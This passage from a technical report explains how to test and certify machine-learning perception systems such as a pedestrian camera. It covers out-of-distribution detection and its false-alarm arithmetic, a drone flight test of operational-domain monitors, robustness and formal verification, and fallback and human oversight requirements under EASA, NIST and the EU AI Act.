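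The last method uses sensors and simple software instead of a network. The sensors measure conditions such as light, speed or altitude, and the software compares them with the limits of the ODD. Torens and Gupta (2025) give the example of a system that is allowed to operate only between 10 am and 2 pm, which a clock can check. Cima and colleagues recommend similar limits for properties of the picture, such as brightness and contrast, and suggest measuring these separately in different parts of the picture. They also warn that brightening a dark picture doesn't restore the missing detail. Such limits are easy to understand and test, but they cover only the conditions that somebody thought to list.

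### Scoring a detector

An OOD detector can err by flagging a familiar picture or by missing an unfamiliar one. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar pictures but raises more false alarms. Researchers plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the area under this curve is the AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

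A deployed system has one threshold, so a second measure is often more useful: the false alarm rate at a fixed detection rate, usually 95%. (Some researchers reverse the roles and report how many unfamiliar pictures get through when the detector accepts 95% of the familiar ones, so readers have to check which is meant.) The two measures can give very different impressions. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, they correspond as follows:

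| AUROC | False alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 82% |
| 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.98 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.90 may look good in a paper, but this detector would flag more than four in ten familiar pictures.

### How many alarms are real

Even a false alarm rate of 5% is far too high for a camera that runs all day. Suppose that the detector checks ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, that 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that the detector catches 90% of those. In an average hour there are then

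35,996 × 0.05 ≈ 1,800 false alarms

3.6 × 0.90 ≈ 3 real alarms

Only about 1 alarm in 560 is real. A car that braked at every alarm would brake every two seconds, and a driver who got a warning each time would soon ignore them all.

The AUROC doesn't reflect this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar frames are. In a test set with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar pictures, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

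For half the alarms to be real on the road, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.009% while the detection rate stayed at 90%. Raising the threshold won't achieve that because, with bell curves of equal width, a threshold high enough for 0.009% would catch only about 21% of unfamiliar frames, and most alarms would still be false. The maker would need a much better detector. It would also need to test about 33,000 independent familiar frames without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate was low enough.

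### Combining frames over time

An obvious remedy is to raise an alarm only after three flagged frames in a row. If the false flags are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, which reduces false alarms from 1,800 an hour to about 4. The system still detects nearly all unfamiliar objects that stay in view. One second contains ten frames, and if misses are also independent, the chance that at least three consecutive frames are flagged is over 99%. The alarm comes 0.2 seconds after the first flag, and in that time a car at 50 km/h travels almost three metres.

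But consecutive frames are rarely independent. Cima and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in a network that processes video. Some errors are isolated, and a tiny change in the picture makes them disappear. Others persist because the input is in a region where the network had little training data, so an error in one frame makes an error in the next more likely. A detector's false alarms can persist in the same way. For example, a shop window full of mannequins might trigger a flag in every frame until the car has passed it. If the 1,800 false flags came in unbroken runs of 30 frames, there would be 60 runs an hour, and every run would satisfy the rule of three in a row.

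If an unfamiliar object stays in view for one second, 3.6 unfamiliar frames an hour amount to one object every 2.8 hours, and the driver would get nearly 170 false alarms in that time.

Persistent misses are worse than persistent false alarms. If the detector's features don't reflect what is unusual about an object, the detector will probably miss it in every frame. Averaging over a longer window can't fix this, because it removes only random noise. To measure how much of its detector's error is random, a maker has to test on whole drives instead of shuffled frames.

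### Choosing the unfamiliar cases

A detector's score depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the testers choose. Telling a street from an X-ray, which researchers call a far case, is much easier than telling a bicycle from a handcycle, a near case. OpenOOD, a public benchmark for image classifiers, tests the two separately. For a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, its far cases include handwritten digits, and its near cases are photographs of other animals and objects. A good result on the digits would be weak evidence of how well a detector would work on a pedestrian camera, which will hardly ever film anything so different from its training data.

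Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, wrote guidelines on choosing test cases for hospital records. They concentrate on near cases, because these are both harder to detect and more relevant. Nobody can test every possible input, so they recommend three kinds of patient group:

- patients whom the study excluded for a fixed reason, such as their age
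- patients whose status can change, for example because they are on a ventilator now but won't be next week
- patients with a disease that is new or rare in the training data, which testers can imitate by removing everyone with a particular disease before training

The team tried this on intensive care records from Amsterdam. The underlying model was meant to predict whether patients would die or have to return after leaving intensive care, so the familiar cases were patients on their last day there. The researchers compared six detectors, most of which estimate how common a patient's combination of values is in the training data. All but one were better at recognising patients as unfamiliar the further those patients were from discharge. The best was a normalising flow, a network that learns the probability distribution of the data. It was nearly perfect for patients four or five days from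 discharge.

The detectors did worse on COVID-19, which was missing from the training data. The flow had an AUROC above 0.90, while three others only exceeded 0.70. If the scores followed the bell curves assumed in the table, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 that caught 95% of COVID-19 patients would also flag 43% of ordinary patients, which would make it hard to use in a clinic.

These results are from 2021 and cover one hospital unit, so the ranking of the detectors matters less today than how they were tested. Zadorozhny and colleagues also warn that a detector may treat members of a small but familiar group as unfamiliar, a risk that extends well beyond hospitals. Patients with an uncommon outcome might then never get a prediction, although the developers had included them on purpose. The researchers advise checking the scores of such groups separately and having clinicians examine which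 values triggered an alarm.

The pedestrian camera's maker could copy the third kind of group by training a version of the model and detector without any pictures of wheelchair users, then checking whether the detector flags such pictures. This would test the method rather than the product, because the version on sale should have been trained on pictures of wheelchair users.

### A flight test of domain monitoring

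Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested direct monitoring in flight. They imagined an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing pad. A neural network checks images from a camera under the aircraft for people. The team tested this with a six-rotor drone instead of a taxi and mannequins instead of people. The flights took place in October 2022, and the paper appeared in September 2025.

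The network's ODD allowed heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, and a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical, all inside a marked area of an airfield. One monitor compared sensor readings with these limits. A second calculated the brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edge detail in each picture. It could check these values against fixed limits or use the Mahalanobis distance to compare them with values from the training pictures. The software treated the network's output as trustworthy only if neither monitor flagged a problem.

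On some of the twelve flights, the team deliberately broke the limits by flying at heights of 10 and 80 metres, flying at 15 metres per second, and tilting the camera by 45 degrees. It then picked 587 of the 6,993 pictures at random and marked the mannequins by hand. In this sample, 74% of the network's detections were correct (its precision), and it found 51% of the mannequins (its recall). After the team removed the pictures taken outside the ODD, precision rose to 96% and recall to 87%.

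The improvement shows that the limits were sensible, but its size depends on how many flights went outside them. An operator who always stayed inside the ODD would see no gain from the monitor. With a recall of 87%, the network still missed 13% of the mannequins in the conditions it was meant for. Some of these may have been detections with a badly placed outline, which the scoring counted as misses. A monitor that checks height and speed can't help with any of these misses.

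The last flight shows why the team used a second monitor. They blurred the pictures by sticking three layers of transparent tape over the lens. A check of height, speed and angle would have found nothing wrong, because the drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down. Brightness, saturation and entropy were also similar to those on the other flights. Only the edge score differed clearly. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was at most 0.01 for every blurred picture and at least 0.1 for every other picture, so any threshold in between would have separated them perfectly. Three layers of tape are a severe fault, though, and a slightly greasy lens would be harder to detect.

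Torens and colleagues point out that a stricter cutoff makes the remaining output more reliable but leaves the aircraft without output more often. Their design has a warning light and a count of the pictures flagged in the past 30 seconds, which a pilot can use to judge whether to abort. The monitors were not connected to the autopilot, so the test did not show whether an aircraft could act on the alarms safely.

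### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

A network can get unfamiliar pictures right, and it can also make errors on familiar ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pictures are unfamiliar, and that the network gets 20% of these wrong but only 1% of the other 9,900. It makes 20 errors on unfamiliar pictures and 99 on familiar ones. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would flag only the 100 unfamiliar pictures, including 80 that the network got right, and would miss 99 of the 119 errors. Anyone who wants to catch errors might therefore conclude that detecting unfamiliar pictures is the wrong approach.

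This is a good argument against using an OOD detector as the only safeguard. Catching errors on familiar pictures requires methods that check the output itself. But the detector also shows when the test results no longer apply. A miss rate measured on dry streets in daylight is evidence only about those conditions. The camera may work well in snow, but the maker has no data to prove it, and the safety case doesn't cover it.

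The maker can measure how useful the alarms are in practice by comparing the network's error rates on flagged and unflagged pictures. If the two rates are equal, the alarms interrupt the system without making it safer. The flight test provides this kind of evidence for limits on height, speed and camera angle, since recall was much lower when the team included pictures from outside those limits.

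Engineers also disagree about how far a safety case may rely on an OOD detector. Cima and colleagues describe an automatic taxiing system for aircraft in which an autoencoder flags unfamiliar images. Its designers did not trust this detector enough to enforce safety with it, so they relied on other checks such as satellite positioning. Cima and colleagues, however, consider OOD detection essential. They want developers to give the detector a high level of assurance together with the network, and to estimate carefully how often it would miss OOD data. Their position is more consistent, because a guarantee that holds only for familiar inputs is of little use unless something can reliably identify unfamiliar ones. It is also much harder to put into practice, because nobody has a representative sample of unexpected inputs.

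### Whether a detector could fail

The guidance from EASA and the hospital guidelines fix different parts of a test:

| What a test must fix | EASA, DA-02 and EXP-05: monitoring in use | EASA, LM-13 and IMP-10: tests before use | Zadorozhny and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Detection of OOD inputs and of inputs outside the ODD | Robustness in adverse conditions | Detection of patients unlike the training data |
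| Metric | Open | Applicant chooses | AUROC |
| Threshold | Open | Applicant chooses | None |
| Test conditions | The applicant's own ODD | OOD test cases, without saying which | Three kinds of patient group |
| Sample size and confidence | Open | Open | Open |
| Consequence of failing | None beyond EASA's judgement | None beyond EASA's judgement | The developer picks another detector |

An applicant could satisfy the wording of DA-02 with a detector that flags only completely black pictures. Under another objective, DA-10, the applicant should verify every requirement it has written, so a vague requirement leads to an easy check.

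DA-02 does let the maker commit to specific numbers. For the pedestrian camera, it could require the detector to flag at least 90% of unfamiliar objects within half a second and to raise no more than one false alarm an hour on ordinary drives. Supporting either figure with 95% confidence takes little data. To support the 90% figure, the detector would have to flag all of 29 unfamiliar objects tested. For the false-alarm limit, three hours of driving without a false alarm would be enough, provided that they include many different streets.

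The difficulty is choosing the 29 objects. A maker that chooses them can use objects that are easy to detect because they look nothing like the training data, such as elephants and hot-air balloons. It would be better for an assessor to choose objects closer to the training data, such as handcycles or people carrying ladders, and keep the list from the developers until the test. The 90% would still apply only to the kinds of object the assessor had thought of.

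## Testing robustness to changed inputs

The pedestrian camera has to keep working despite low sun, a greasy lens or vibration. These occur every week, so an alarm for unfamiliar pictures does little to help. To test robustness to these conditions, testers change the input, by a known amount where they can, and count how many more people the camera misses.

### What the documents mean by robustness

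EASA uses one word for ordinary conditions and another for bad ones. A model is stable if small fluctuations in its input, such as sensor noise, hardly affect its output. It is robust if it still works in adverse conditions such as snow or fog. Three objectives cover these properties:

| Objective | What varies | Example for the camera |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11: stability of the learning algorithm | The training | Developers retrain with another random start, or with some wrong labels, and compare the resulting models |
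| LM-12: stability of the trained model | The input, within ordinary limits | Slight sensor noise, everywhere in the operational design domain (ODD) |
| LM-13: robustness of the trained model | The input, in adverse conditions | Low sun or a dirty lens, plus out-of-distribution pictures and deliberate attacks |

If five training runs that differ only in their random start give miss rates between 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 4,000, a good test result for one version is weak evidence about the next. The maker still has to test the version it sells, so LM-11 matters most for later updates.

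The border between LM-12 and LM-13 is unclear because EASA lists edge and corner cases (rare values of one condition, and rare combinations of several) under both. A maker that sets a strict pass mark for fluctuations and a lenient one for adverse conditions could count blur from vibration as an adverse condition, to be held to the lenient mark.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC don't make this distinction. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) report that the first part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. Taken literally, that would require the pedestrian camera to work in total darkness.

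The series covers only neural networks. Part 1, ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is an overview of existing methods. Part 2, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), explains how to choose and apply formal methods, which prove properties mathematically. Part 3 will do the same for statistical methods. ISO circulated a draft of Part 3 for comment in December 2025 (ISO, 2025) and has since registered the final draft for formal approval.

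Tamponi and colleagues argue that "robust" means little without stating which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and against which changes. They compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. Both measured how well the network separated sick from healthy cases before and after a change. In the kidney cancer study, the researchers used six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the tuberculosis study, the researchers trained the network on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Either network could be called "robust" without any evidence that it would pass the other's test.

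According to Mondaq's summary, AESIA's Guide 10 leaves it to the provider to set robustness objectives and metrics, design, run and record experiments, interpret the results, and decide whether the system meets the objectives. The guide also calls for tests on hardware with memory and speed similar to those of the deployed system. EASA's Objectives IMP-09 and IMP-10 similarly call for repeating the stability and robustness tests on the version that runs in the product. Developers often round a model's numbers to fit it on a small chip, which can change a borderline detection.

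### A corruption test, step by step

The most common statistical method is a corruption test, in which testers add disturbances to ordinary test data with image-editing software or a simulator. For the camera, it could work like this:

1. The testers take the disturbances from the ODD. Here they choose sensor noise, blur from vibration, dirt on the lens and low sun.
2. They define severity levels in physical terms, such as dirt that covers 5%, 10% or 20% of the lens. The highest level should reach the limit of the ODD.
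3. They apply every disturbance at every level to the same 10,000 encounters. Any difference in misses then comes from the disturbance, because the pedestrians are the same.
4. They report each result separately.
5. They compare each result with a threshold they wrote down beforehand, here fewer than 1 miss in 1,000 encounters with 95% confidence.

A camera exactly at this threshold would miss 10 people in 10,000 encounters on average, and would have about a 3% chance of missing 4 or fewer. The camera therefore passes a condition if it has at most 4 misses. Suppose that these are the results:

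| Misses in 10,000 encounters | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Blur from vibration | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Dirt on the lens | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Low sun | 2 | 6 | 31 |

The camera misses about 1 person in 1,900 on average, which is well within the threshold, but it doesn't meet the threshold in three of the twelve conditions. In severe low sun, it misses 1 person in 323. The maker could retrain the model and test it on new encounters, or narrow the operational design domain (ODD) so that the system switches off when the sun is very low.

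A good camera can also fail if it has to pass in every condition. One that misses 1 person in 5,000 in all twelve conditions has about a 5% chance of failing each of them. If the results were independent, it would have a 48% chance of failing at least one. The maker can reduce this risk by testing the camera on more encounters, but should not do so by averaging the results across conditions.

### Field trials

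A corruption test is reliable only if it simulates dirt or sunlight realistically. To check this, the maker could mount two cameras side by side, one with a clean lens and one with a dirty one, and film 500 encounters with people. The testers then add artificial dirt to the clean pictures. If the model misses 10 people in the artificially dirty pictures and 30 in the really dirty ones, the simulation is too mild, and the maker has to correct it before relying on the larger test.

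Field trials also include combinations of conditions nobody thought to simulate, such as low sun through a greasy lens on a cobbled street. But testers can't produce most conditions on demand, and rare ones such as low sun take many drives to collect. They can create some disturbances on purpose, as the German Aerospace Center did when it put tape over a drone's lens. The AI Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which, as Tamponi and colleagues explain, companies can test systems in real or nearly real conditions under a national authority's supervision.

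### Proving that small changes don't matter

Testing can try only some of the possible changes to an image, while formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover all changes up to a certain size.

Take a tiny network that looks at two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂ on a scale from 0 to 1. It calculates

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.4

and reports a person if the score is above zero. For a picture with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, the score is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the network reports a person. The verifier has to find out whether it still does so if each pixel changes by up to 0.1.

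A quick method calculates the ranges of h₁ and h₂ separately. For the permitted changes, h₁ is at least 0.6 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so the score is at least 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.3. This bound is inconclusive because it allows a negative score. However, h₁ is lowest when x₁ is low and h₂ is highest when x₁ is high, so the two extremes can't occur together. A more careful method uses the fact that h₁ and h₂ both stay above zero here, which simplifies the score to x₁ − 0.4. This is at least 0.1, so the network reports a person for every permitted change, including those nobody has tried.

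The guarantee fails if the inputs can change by up to 0.2. For example, when x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.5, the score is −0.1 and the network fails to detect the person. The analysis is also harder, because h₂ can now be zero or positive and the verifier has to check both cases. Each additional unit like this can double the number of cases, so 20 can produce about a million. Modern tools use a method called branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases only where the quick calculation is too imprecise.

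### What a local guarantee leaves out

The proof is local, meaning it applies only to one picture and its close neighbours. A photograph of the same person taken a metre further away needs a new proof. In 2024 EASA called formal methods promising for LM-13 but said they "appear to be limited to local evaluations".

The input changes involved are tiny. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks in an annual contest between verification tools. In one set of tasks, each pixel may change by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3%. In another, for indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre.

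Fog that raises the brightness of a dark coat from 0.2 to 0.5 changes its pixels by almost ten times the 3% limit. Raising the limit to 30% wouldn't help, because letting every pixel change that much would permit pictures in which the person has faded completely into the background, where no network could find them.

Galibert and colleagues, in research for EASA, distinguish changes at the level of pixels, domains, objects, scenes and scenarios. For a camera, noise is a pixel-level change, while fog or a new lens affects the whole domain. A carnival costume changes an object, and a person lying in the road makes a scene unusual. A child running out after a ball is a scenario, because it unfolds over several seconds. The usual local robustness guarantee covers only pixel-level changes.

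The contest's traffic-sign networks show how a change at the domain level can reduce accuracy. Their developers trained them on German signs, and the best one recognised 96% of German test signs but only 82% of Chinese ones, although the test used only categories that exist in both countries. The verification tasks for each network concern small changes to three German pictures, so proofs for all three would not have revealed the drop in China. Similarly, a hospital can't infer that a model will work with its own scanner from a proof about another hospital's scans.

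The National Academies point out that simple pixel changes often can't represent a change in the weather. They suggest training a second network to generate realistic changes and verifying the model together with this generator. One set of tasks in the competition does this for handwritten digits that lean to one side. A proof covering fog would apply to real roads only if the generated fog resembled real fog, which someone would have to check by other means.

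### What verification tools can handle

In 2025 the National Academies judged verification to be "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models. The 2026 competition gives little reason to revise that judgment. Its object detector, a simplified version of a widely used design, works on images of 52 by 52 pixels. A 512 by 512 image has 97 times as many pixels. The competition also includes VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the VGG16 tasks change only a single pixel.

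Networks with few inputs are easier to verify. The contest includes 45 networks for the drone collision avoidance system ACAS Xu, each with five inputs that describe an encounter between two aircraft. The tools try to prove properties of these networks for whole ranges of encounters. Another set of tasks requires proofs about controllers with two to six inputs, covering every state in a bounded region. EASA's remark about local evaluations is therefore too pessimistic for small networks like these, though it is fair for cameras.

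An assessor also has to trust the verification tool. Ladner and colleagues tested thirteen tools in a competition in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the tool in fourth place had 94. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check because the competition does not yet require tools to supply a proof that another program can verify. Until it does, an assessor could reduce the risk of relying on a wrong answer by running two independently written tools.

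Rounding creates another gap between the proof and the deployed system. Many verification tools assume exact arithmetic, but real chips round numbers, so a network may behave differently in the car than in the proof when an input is very close to a decision boundary. This is a good reason to repeat the tests on the final hardware, even for a verified model.

### Deliberate attacks

Under LM-13, applicants should include "adversarial" test cases, which don't follow from the written requirements but may disrupt the model. EASA suggests using optimisation tools to find inputs an attacker might use, then adding those inputs to the training data. The maker then needs new attacks to test the retrained model. AESIA's guide treats cybersecurity as central to robustness, according to Mondaq, and requires that protection against attacks does not weaken over time.

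The error rate from ordinary testing doesn't measure the risk of a deliberate attack. If a car's vision system misreads one picture in a billion, drivers will hardly ever meet that picture by chance, but an attacker who has found it can show it to every car that passes.

Passing a set of known attacks is weak evidence of robustness because a new attacker may search differently. The verification competition includes networks whose designers deliberately hid counterexamples that standard search methods have trouble finding. A tester who used only those methods could easily conclude that the networks were safe. Tamponi and colleagues cite research in which training against attacks on poor-quality data made models look more robust than they were, because the test attacks were too weak. A useful test report therefore states which attacks the testers tried, how strong those attacks were, and whether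 the testers could adapt them to the model.

Formal proofs are stronger here because they cover all attacks within the permitted changes, including unknown ones. They don't cover attacks that go beyond those changes, such as altering a few pixels drastically instead of all pixels slightly.

### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Protecting a network against worst-case changes can considerably reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list six networks trained with recent methods intended to make proofs possible. For each, the table gives the accuracy on unaltered pictures and the certified accuracy, the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the winning tool proved that no permitted change alters the answer.

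| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% |

CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are public collections of small photographs. On CIFAR-10, training the standard network to withstand changes four times as large lowered its ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points. The wide network at 2/255 was more accurate than the standard one, but the tool could prove less about its robustness. Part of this gap may be due to the tool's time limit, which it reached on 14% of the pictures for the wide network and 7% for the standard one. On TinyImageNet, the wide network did slightly better on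 both measures, though differences this small could be due to chance.

Some kinds of robustness reduce accuracy more than others. Tamponi and colleagues cite studies in which larger and more varied datasets made models more robust to noise, and studies in which certain network designs balanced accuracy and resistance to attacks better than others. For everyday disturbances, more data can improve both accuracy and robustness, since a photograph of a pedestrian in low sun is an example of both a pedestrian and the lighting.

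Where there is a trade-off, the maker can calculate whether it is worthwhile. Suppose that version A of the camera misses 0.5 people per 10,000 in ordinary light and 50 in low sun, while version B misses 0.7 and 5. With 2% of encounters in low sun, the overall rates per 10,000 are

A: 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.49

B: 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 5 ≈ 0.79

Version B is safer and meets the overall threshold of 1 in 10,000, although it is worse in ordinary light. Version A has the lower overall rate only if fewer than about 1 encounter in 230 happens in low sun. Even then, people who usually walk in low sun, such as children walking to school in winter, would be much worse off with version A.

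### How demanding the requirements are

LM-12 is more specific about the test conditions than about the other five items a test has to fix, because it requires stability tests across the whole operational design domain (ODD). The applicant chooses the metric and the threshold, as under LM-02, but the disturbances must be realistic in size. AESIA's guide, as Mondaq describes it, has no such restriction, so a provider could choose an easy objective, meet it and declare the system robust.

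Tamponi and colleagues propose standards for each field that list the relevant disturbances and link them to suitable tests. They also propose a shared collection of methods that providers can add to. The Commission's request to the standards bodies also allows specifications for particular uses. But in a report, the Commission's own research centre prefers a few general requirements, with rules for single sectors only where strictly necessary.

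There is a strong case for giving each field its own list of disturbances to test. A standard for pedestrian detection could require tests with the sun 5 degrees above the horizon and still let the maker and the authority set the permitted miss rate. That would stop a maker from testing only at noon, which a general rule about "adverse conditions" does not clearly prevent. Makers might then neglect disturbances that aren't on the list, so here too an assessor should add a few without telling the maker in advance.

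## Detecting failures in operation and falling back safely

A pedestrian camera will miss some people on the road even if it passes every robustness test. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports that George Pappas, chair of the National Academies committee, said people in machine learning may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, while engineers of safety-critical systems want about one error in a billion. Thomas Dietterich, another committee member, said that such systems must detect when a mistake is probably happening and switch to a more reliable backup.

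A fallback protects a pedestrian only if the car detects that the camera is probably wrong, detects it early enough, and switches to something safer, and if that safer option is working at that moment. If each of these four steps succeeds 95% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, all four succeed in 0.95⁴, or 81%, of cases. A camera that misses 1 person in 1,000 then leaves about 1 in 5,400 unprotected. To reach 1 in 10,000, each step would have to succeed 97.4% of the time.

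A chain like this can't make up for a poor component. To reduce the error rate of a model with 95% accuracy to one in a billion, the chain would have to catch all but 1 in 50 million of the model's errors.

### The time available

The car has to start braking while there is still room to stop. If a person comes into view d metres ahead, and the car travels at speed v and can brake at rate a, the time left before it must brake is

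t = (d − v²/2a) / v

A car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 8 m/s² must start braking within 1.3 seconds to stop before it reaches a person 30 metres ahead. At 30 km/h it has 3.1 seconds, so slowing down at the first sign of uncertainty more than doubles the time available for every later step. According to Frueh, the National Academies report similarly recommends that a car slow down and take more pictures when its uncertainty is high.

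The right fallback depends on the situation. Stopping is usually safe on a town street but may cause a collision on a motorway, and an aircraft in flight can't stop. Switching off the failed component may not be enough. EASA gives the example of an AI system that talks with the pilot. If noise or a stressed voice makes speech recognition unreliable, merely muting it is "neither sufficient nor acceptable", according to EASA. The system should announce that it is about to stop using speech and offer another channel, such as a screen.

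The backup must also keep working despite whatever caused the failure. If the cause is a dirty camera lens, radar is a better backup than a second program that uses images from the same camera.

### What NIST, EASA and the AI Act ask for

Measure 2.6 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) calls for a demonstration that the system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". The safety metrics should reflect real-time monitoring and response times. Another item calls for the organisation to document those knowledge limits. NIST says the framework's actions are not a checklist, and it is revising the framework.

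Under EASA's objectives, the system should indicate how confident it is in its output (EXP-04) and monitor whether its outputs stay within specified performance limits (EXP-06) and whether its confidence stays within a specified level (EXP-07). EXP-06 is hard to meet because a car can't measure its own miss rate while driving. It can only check whether its outputs are plausible. For example, a pedestrian who vanishes between two frames or moves at 100 km/h suggests an error.

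Under EASA's Objectives SRM-01 and SRM-02, the applicant decides whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection and, if so, provides it. EASA suggests monitoring the learned component's output, disabling the component when necessary and recovering with a traditional backup. It may require the backup to be independent of the component. The extra layer can make up for gaps in explaining or testing the model, but not for a weak safety assessment of the whole system.

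For now, EASA will not accept applications in which any learned part of an aircraft system needs assurance level A or B, the two strictest. Conventional equipment therefore still handles the functions whose failure would have the most serious consequences.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, in proportion to each system's risks, autonomy and context of use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says these people should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it when necessary and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

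| What a test must fix | NIST, Measure 2.6 | EASA, EXP-06, EXP-07 and SRM-02 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Safe failure beyond the system's knowledge limits | Outputs and confidence within limits; recovery through a backup | People can understand, override and stop the system |
| Metric | Open, but should reflect monitoring and response times | Open | Open |
| Threshold | The organisation's own risk tolerance | Applicant specifies the limits | None |
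| Test conditions | Include use beyond the knowledge limits | The applicant's own ODD | Open |
| Sample size and confidence | Open | Open | Open |
| Consequence of failing | None; the framework is voluntary | EASA's judgement | The Act's penalties, once the duty applies |

A carmaker could meet the wording of Measure 2.6 with a single demonstration in which the car stops after someone covers the camera lens. That would provide little evidence that the car responds safely when the camera fails to detect a person on a clear day.

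### Passing doubtful cases to a person

Clinical decisions can usually wait longer than driving decisions, so a clinical system can fall back on a specialist. In selective prediction, the model gives a result only when its confidence is high and passes the remaining cases to a person. IDx-DR did this in its trial by rejecting unusable photographs, and it gave a result for about 96% of the patients the graders could assess.

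Suppose that a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. If the clinic passes on the 100 most doubtful cases and these contain 30 of the errors, the model makes 20 errors in the remaining 900, or 2.2% instead of 5%. Passing on more cases might give these results:

| Cases passed on | Errors among them | Coverage | Errors in the cases the model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) |
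| 100 | 30 | 90% | 20 of 900 (2.2%) |
| 200 | 40 | 80% | 10 of 800 (1.3%) |
| 300 | 45 | 70% | 5 of 700 (0.7%) |

Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible confidence threshold. Suppose a clinic's model gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong when it answers them all. If its confidence figures were useless, the cases it left unanswered would be random and the curve would stay flat at 5%. If the figures were perfect, the curve would reach zero at 95% coverage, because the 50 unanswered cases would be the 50 errors.

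Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful curve, because a model that gives every answer the same confidence can be well calibrated. The curve depends on how the answers rank by confidence.

The curve also leaves out the specialist's errors. In the example, the model would have been right in 70 of the 100 cases it passed on. If the specialist gets 90 of them right, the total falls from 50 errors to 30. If the specialist gets only 70 right, the total stays at 50 and the clinic has paid for 100 extra examinations. A specialist may well do worse on these cases than on ordinary ones, since blurred or borderline photographs are difficult for people too. A clinic should therefore measure the combined error rate of the model and the specialist.

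### Noticing a person the camera has missed

When an AI system's diagnosis is doubtful, the clinic can check the confidence score that comes with it. A vision system that misses a pedestrian reports no detection and therefore no confidence score, so its monitor has to assess the whole image.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tried to predict such misses. They took a widely used object detector, YOLOv8, and labelled each training picture "safe" if the detector had found everyone in it and "unsafe" if it had missed at least one person. A second network, DINO, which had learned general features of images without human labels, processed the same pictures. The team then trained a small network to convert the internal signals of each into a list of 64 numbers, a and b, and compared their directions:

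similarity = a · b / (|a| |b|)

A value near 1 means the two lists point in nearly the same direction, and the monitor accepts the picture. Two random lists of this length are nearly always at close to a right angle to each other, which gives a value near 0. Pictures that either network handles poorly should therefore tend to trigger an alarm.

The test used 2,693 everyday photographs containing 10,777 people, and the detector alone found 64.3% of them. The researchers set the monitor to flag about 5% of the safe pictures by mistake. In the pictures it accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people. Three methods designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs raised the figure only to between 65.1% and 65.5%, which would be expected if most misses occur on familiar kinds of picture.

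The comparison favours the new monitor because those three methods were given no examples of failure. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the comparison of directions with an ordinary learned classifier, using the same labels and both networks, they still got 83.7%. A classifier that used only DINO's signals got 69.1%. The gain seems to come mainly from combining the two networks rather than from comparing directions.

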